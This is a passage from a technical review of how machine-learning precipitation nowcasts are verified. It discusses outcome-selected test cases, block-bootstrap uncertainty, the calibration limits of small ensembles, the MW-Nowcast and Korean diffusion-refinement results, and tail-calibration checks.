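| | Random | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

On the rain-rich test set, the strongest guidance gave the best mean-rank bias, light-rain frequency bias, CSI and threshold-weighted CRPS. The main sign of a problem was the frequency bias for heavy rain, which rose to 2.25. On random cases, the same setting forecast heavy rain more than six times as often as it occurred, and its threshold-weighted CRPS was 46% worse than without guidance. Weighted scores from the rain-rich set again matched those from random cases, so a developer could have found the problem without a second test set.

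CSI rose with guidance even on random cases, so it would have misled developers on either test set. The threshold-weighted CRPS gave the right answer only on random cases, because a proper score is no longer proper when testers select cases by outcome.

Earlier tests on SEVIR may therefore have made guidance look less harmful than it would be in ordinary weather. The largest JWS model gained CSI there with little apparent harm, but SEVIR's selection favours wetter forecasts.

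The same danger applies to anything developers tune on rain-rich cases, including probability cut-offs, calibration corrections and the stopping point for training.

### The case for rain-rich training

The strongest argument for training on extra rain is that the training data would otherwise contain too little of it. *SEVIR* avoids uniform random sampling because it can under-represent severe weather. *RainAtlas* (2026), a dataset for adding detail to coarse rain maps, uses a sampling formula based on DGMR's because random sampling may make estimates of heavy rain unreliable. *Generative and deterministic deep learning models comparison for fine-scale precipitation retrievals* (2026) describes oversampling heavy rain to train networks that estimate current rain from satellite images.

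The German experiment supports this practice. On random cases, the model with rain-rich training had a 5% lower threshold-weighted CRPS than the other model and a higher CSI at all three thresholds. At 9.6 mm/h, its CSI was 0.017, versus 0.010 for the other model. Both values are very low, which is unsurprising for forecasts made without radar. Both models forecast moderate and heavy rain too rarely, but the one with rain-rich training was closer to the right frequency. However, it also produced more false light rain.

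Developers could also keep the extra rainy cases but weight the training loss by $1/a(y)$, which in theory restores the correct distribution. Ravuri and colleagues tried this for DGMR and found no significant advantage. Metzl and colleagues trained a third model this way, and its calibration shifted nearly as much as with random training. They consider rain-rich training acceptable as long as developers evaluate and tune on representative cases or use weights. They also recommend recording every case's chance of inclusion and never setting it to zero.

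The size of the gain from rain-rich training is less certain than the effect of the test set, because the researchers trained each model only once. Their confidence intervals cover variation in the test weather but not differences between training runs, so retraining with new random starting weights might give a larger or smaller gain. They also studied only one network design and one sampling formula.

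Selecting the test cases causes the reversal between test sets, whatever the type of model, but the size of the reversal depends on how predictable the rain is. The German model's scores hardly changed between 0 and 30 minutes because most of its difficulty was in estimating even the current rain from satellite images. A nowcast that starts from radar is much more certain about the next five minutes, so selection should distort its test less at first. The distortion should grow with lead time as the rain becomes harder to predict, but the experiment did not measure this.

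## Heavy rain: rare events and few members

Ravuri and colleagues found rain above 10 mm/h in only 3 of every 10,000 grid cells in the UK radar sample from 2019. That is still several hundred cells per map and tens of millions over a year, but the cells are clustered. A storm core 10 km across covers about 80 cells, and if it lasts an hour it appears in 12 successive maps, so one storm produces over 900 cases of heavy rain.

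Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 cells a 30% chance of exceeding 10 mm/h. If the cells were independent, the observed frequency would typically be within 1.4 percentage points of 30%. If the cells instead belonged to ten storms, and within each storm either every cell exceeded the threshold or none did, the observed frequency would typically be within 14 points. A point at 16% or 44% on the reliability diagram would then be weak evidence of poor calibration.

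### Resampling whole weeks

A block bootstrap estimates this uncertainty without a model of how cells depend on each other. For a 27-week test period, a program draws 27 weeks at random, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the scores gives the 95% confidence interval. Because the program draws whole weeks, all the cells of a storm normally stay together, so a large storm doesn't count as thousands of separate cases.

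Any particular week is missing from 36% of the resamples. If all the heavy rain fell in one week, more than a third of the resamples would contain none. The bootstrap can reveal that a result depends on one storm, but not how a storm outside the test period would have changed that result.

Ravuri and colleagues ran a permutation test, swapping two systems' scores in randomly chosen weeks and checking how often this gave a difference as large as the real one. They kept only every other week, 26 in all, so that a storm at the end of one week couldn't also affect the next week in the test.

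The right block length for resampling depends on how long the weather or its effects last. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) resamples single days, and the uncertainty bands on its reliability diagrams are too narrow to see easily, even though its thresholds go up to 10 mm in six hours. Those bands may understate the uncertainty, because a storm that continues past midnight counts as two independent cases. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) resamples whole events, which avoids splitting storms. *Hapi* (2026), on forecasts of land-surface conditions, uses 30-day blocks because river catchments can stay wet for a long time. Its conclusion held for blocks of 7 to 60 days, but each resample contained only five or six of the 60-day blocks.

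### What four perfect members can show

More storms don't solve the other problem, which is having few members. Four members can state only five probabilities: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Suppose the members are perfect, meaning that they and the observation come from the same distribution, and that true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the true chance is $q$, all $M$ members miss the event with probability $(1-q)^M$. Among the occasions when they all miss it, the event happens with frequency

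$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(1-q)^M\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^M\,dq}=\frac{1}{M+2}.$$

When no member shows the event, it still happens one time in six with four members and one time in 22 with 20. More generally, if $k$ of $M$ members show the event, it happens with frequency $(k+1)/(M+2)$.

The true chance of heavy rain is close to zero in most grid cells. For the last column of this table, we therefore assume that 95 cells in 100 have a 1% chance and the other five have a 40% chance.

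| Members showing the event | Stated chance | Observed frequency, even spread | Observed frequency, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 33% | 13% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 67% | 40% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 83% | 40% |

Both curves are flatter than the diagonal, which usually indicates overconfidence, but here the only cause is the small number of members. The diagonal is therefore the wrong standard for a small ensemble. Testers can get a better one by treating one member as the observation and plotting a reliability curve for the rest, because a perfect ensemble with one member fewer would have that curve.

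In the heavy-rain example, about 40% of heavy rain falls in cells where none of the four members forecasts it. With 20 members, the figure is 26%.

Few members also lower the Brier skill score. If a calibrated ensemble would have skill $S$ with unlimited members, its expected skill with $M$ members is

$$S-\frac{1-S}{M}.$$

In the example, skill falls from 25% with unlimited members to less than 7% with four and about −50% with one. Skill is positive only if $S$ is above 50% with one member, or above 9% with ten.

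### MW-Nowcast: six hours ahead with four members

*MW-Nowcast* describes a Microsoft system that forecasts six hours ahead for squares 256 km wide on a 2 km grid. One part of the network uses 90 minutes of radar maps to make a forecast that all ensemble members share, and a flow model generates the differences between members. The two parts train together, so the flow model learns to add what the shared forecast leaves out. In a storm near Beijing in July 2025, the shared forecast had no skill for rain above 64 mm/h after about three hours, while the ensemble still had some until about five hours.

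The main score is a version of CSI that allows for small errors in position. It expands every cell above the threshold, forecast or observed, into a square of five by five cells. If a forecast puts one intense cell 4 km too far east, the two squares share 15 of the 35 cells they cover, so the CSI is 0.43 instead of zero. The next table gives this score for the US. NowcastNet is an earlier generative network, and SimVPv2 makes a single forecast.

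| System | 16 mm/h, 2 hours | 64 mm/h, 2 hours | 16 mm/h, 6 hours | 64 mm/h, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW-Nowcast | 0.284 | 0.160 | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| NowcastNet | 0.192 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| pysteps | 0.089 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| SimVPv2 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

MW-Nowcast also had the lowest CRPS of the three ensembles in the US, Europe and China. But pysteps had a lower CRPS than NowcastNet, even though its CSI at 16 mm/h in the US was less than half of NowcastNet's after two hours. According to the paper, this is because CRPS gives every location equal weight, so cautious forecasts can score well even if they miss the heavy rain.

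The paper reports neither Brier skill nor a reliability diagram. Its results are good evidence that MW-Nowcast locates heavy rain better than its competitors, but they don't show how often heavy rain follows when one member in four predicts it. The example with perfect members suggests that the frequency could be well below 25%.

The researchers also chose the 4,000 test sequences in each region to emphasise severe storms. A Chinese sequence qualified only if it had strong echoes in every forecast hour and later reached at least 45 dBZ, or about 28 mm/h, near its centre. Selecting sequences by outcome favours systems that keep heavy rain going. The comparison with NowcastNet is fairer than the one with pysteps, because the researchers retrained NowcastNet on the same storm-rich data, whereas pysteps doesn't learn from an archive.

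### Refining a 4 km forecast to 1 km

*Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* tests an ensemble system on 52,325 forecasts, issued every ten minutes throughout 2023. An existing network, exPreCast, makes a single forecast for the Korean Peninsula on a 4 km grid, up to an hour ahead. A diffusion model takes this forecast and the past hour of radar maps and generates corrections on a 1 km grid. Each new set of corrections gives another ensemble member.

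These results are for the 4 km grid at 60 minutes. To calculate CSI, the researchers counted an ensemble forecast as a yes if at least 30% of members exceeded the threshold.

| Forecast | CRPS (mm/h) | CSI, 10 mm/h | CSI, 40 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| exPreCast | 0.1159 | 0.162 | 0.038 |
| 1 member | 0.1382 | 0.169 | 0.047 |
| 10 members | 0.0759 | 0.258 | 0.088 |
| 20 members | 0.0725 | 0.275 | 0.083 |
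| 30 members | 0.0713 | 0.280 | 0.080 |

The CRPS improves with ensemble size as expected from the usual penalty for having few members. The scores for one and ten members imply a CRPS of 0.0690 with unlimited members and an average difference of 0.138 mm/h between any two members. Those values give expected scores of 0.0725 for 20 members and 0.0713 for 30, exactly as published. The researchers take the steady improvement as a sign that the members are diverse, but a badly calibrated ensemble would improve in the same way, as long as its members differed.

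A more informative check compares the average distance between members with their average distance from the observation. The two are equal in a calibrated ensemble. At 60 minutes, both are 0.138 mm/h, so the average spread looks right. At 10 minutes, the members are on average 0.093 mm/h from each other and 0.081 mm/h from the observation, which suggests slightly too much spread.

The excess in the top rank of the 60-minute rank histogram, described earlier, is weaker evidence that the ensemble is too narrow in heavy rain than it appears, because part of the excess probably comes from the choice of cells. The histogram includes cells where either the radar or exPreCast had at least 0.1 mm/h. A wet observation is enough to include a cell but a wet ensemble member isn't, so even a calibrated ensemble would have too many observations in the high ranks. In cells with at least 10 mm/h observed,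 the top rank held about 30% of observations, compared with 3% in a flat histogram, but the paper acknowledges that this narrower selection favours high ranks by construction. The ensemble may still be too narrow in heavy rain, since an average over all cells can hide opposite errors.

At the 10 mm/h threshold, the Brier skill score was positive with ten or more members. As members were added, the score rose and the reliability curve moved towards the diagonal. A perfect ensemble would show both changes too, so neither is much evidence of the quality of the underlying distribution.

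At 40 mm/h, the CSI fell as the ensemble grew from 10 to 30 members. The 30% rule may explain this. If each member has a 20% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least three of 10 members will exceed it 32% of the time, but at least nine of 30 will do so only 13% of the time. The smaller ensemble therefore produces more alarms by chance, and when most heavy rain goes undetected, extra alarms can raise the CSI.

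The paper highlights two severe events, a monsoon storm and Typhoon Khanun. An hour ahead, the 30-member alarm detected 47% and 38%, respectively, of the cells above 10 mm/h that exPreCast had missed, and it kept about 95% of exPreCast's hits. These figures cover 576 forecasts but only two storms. Over the whole year, the alarm detected 31% of the missed cells at 10 mm/h. At 40 mm/h, it detected only 6% of the missed cells and lost 52% of exPreCast's hits, but its CSI was still higher than exPreCast's because it removed 83% of the false alarms.

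### The maximum over a block is a different event

The researchers calculated CRPS from the average rain in each 4 km cell. For CSI, Brier skill and the reliability diagram, they used the highest value among the 16 smaller cells inside it. A forecast probability for 10 mm/h is therefore the chance of rain above 10 mm/h somewhere in the 4 km cell.

If each small cell has a 2% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one of the 16 cells in a block exceeds it is 2% when they always exceed it together and 28% when they are independent. Calibration for blocks therefore depends on how the cells are correlated, and a forecast that is well calibrated for blocks may not be for single cells.

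Changing the event can also change which forecast wins. These are the CSI values at 60 minutes.

| Event | exPreCast | 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 mm/h in a 4 km block | 0.162 | 0.280 |
| Above 10 mm/h in a 1 km cell | 0.180 | 0.214 |
| Above 40 mm/h in a 4 km block | 0.038 | 0.080 |
| Above 40 mm/h in a 1 km cell | 0.039 | 0.021 |

At 40 mm/h, the ensemble has twice exPreCast's CSI for blocks but about half for single cells. One likely reason is that 30% of the members may predict intense rain somewhere in a block but place it in different 1 km cells. The researchers caution that exPreCast's 1 km forecast is only interpolated from its 4 km one, but that should lower its single-cell score, so it probably doesn't explain exPreCast's lead there. The block result matters more for a district flood warning, while the single-cell result is closer to what the user needs for one underpass.

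The chance of rain over several hours also depends on how the hours are related. If each of six hours has a 10% chance of rain, the chance of any rain is 47% when the hours are independent and 10% when they are always wet or dry together. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* includes a control forecast that adds up independent draws for each hour. Its probabilities were too high over most of the range, which the paper attributes to wet hours clustering together.

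### What average scores miss in the tail

Even with plenty of storms and members, an average score may give little information about how well a forecast handles extremes. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) warn in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* that some properties of CRPS cause problems when it is used to judge forecasts of extremes. They propose using methods from extreme value theory to study how the scores vary from case to case, instead of only their average.

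Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove more generally that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts by their tail behaviour, meaning how quickly the probabilities shrink as the amounts become extreme. The true distribution still gets the best expected score, but a forecast with the wrong tail can get arbitrarily close to that score.

Suppose the true chance of exceeding $u$ mm/h is $e^{-u/2}$, and a forecaster gives 99% weight to this distribution and 1% to another, whose chance of exceeding $u$ is $(1+u/2)^{-2}$. The forecast chance of more than 50 mm/h is then about 1 in 70,000, roughly a million times the true chance of about 1 in 70 billion. But the expected CRPS rises only from 1 to 1.000005 mm/h. The rise is the squared difference between the forecast and true probabilities, integrated over all thresholds, so a 1% weight contributes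 only a ten-thousandth of the integrated squared difference between the two distributions.

One response is to use a threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only heavy rain. With a threshold of 10 mm/h, the forecast's score is 0.002% worse than the ideal, compared with 0.0005% for the ordinary CRPS. This is an improvement, but no realistic test could detect either difference. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) point out that weighted scores have the same limitation, and they prove that combining several scores doesn't remove it.

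The theorem is less of a problem for someone who cares about a specific amount, such as 30 mm/h. Given enough data, the Brier score at that threshold can expose a wrong probability. But in 10,000 independent cases, a true chance of 0.1% produces about 10 events and a chance of 0.2% about 20, so a tester must tell the two apart from these small counts. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

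Allen and colleagues propose testing the calibration of the tail directly, in two parts. The occurrence check divides the observed frequency of rain above a high threshold $t$ by the average stated chance. The ratio should be close to 1. The severity check asks whether, once rain exceeds $t$, the forecast gave the right distribution for the excess. If $F(u)$ is the stated chance of at most $u$ and $y$ is the observed amount, it calculates

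$$Z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}.$$

For example, a forecast gives a 5% chance of more than 10 mm/h and a 1% chance of more than 20 mm/h, and 20 mm/h falls. With $t$ at 10 mm/h, $Z$ is $(0.99-0.95)/0.05=0.8$. Over many such occasions, the values of $Z$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too light.

The severity check uses only cases where heavy rain fell. Selecting cases by outcome ordinarily favours forecasts that exaggerate, but this check avoids that bias by conditioning the forecast on amounts above $t$ before comparing it with the observation, so a correct forecast still passes.

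Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who halves the probability of every rain rate above 10 mm/h passes the severity check but has an occurrence ratio of 2. A forecaster who predicts heavy rain with the right overall frequency but on the wrong days passes the occurrence check but fails the severity check, because the forecasts issued before real storms have tails that are too light and the values of $Z$ bunch near 1. Climatology can pass both checks, so a proper score is still needed.

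The formal definition of tail calibration concerns what happens as the threshold $t$ approaches the largest possible amount, but *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that testers have to choose finite thresholds in practice. In *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026) say that FitzRoy, Apple's system for forecasting US rain up to 24 hours ahead, stays calibrated "even in the tails". They support this with reliability curves at four thresholds, which test occurrence but not severity. The curves leave out bins with fewer than 1,000 samples, but 1,000 samples can still come from a handful of storms.

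FitzRoy's network outputs probabilities directly, so the number of members doesn't limit them. The severity test hardly works for a four-member ensemble. When no member exceeds $t$, the forecast has no distribution above $t$, and $Z$ is defined as 1. In the heavy-rain example with perfect members, this would happen in about 40% of the heavy-rain cases, making the forecast tail look much too light.
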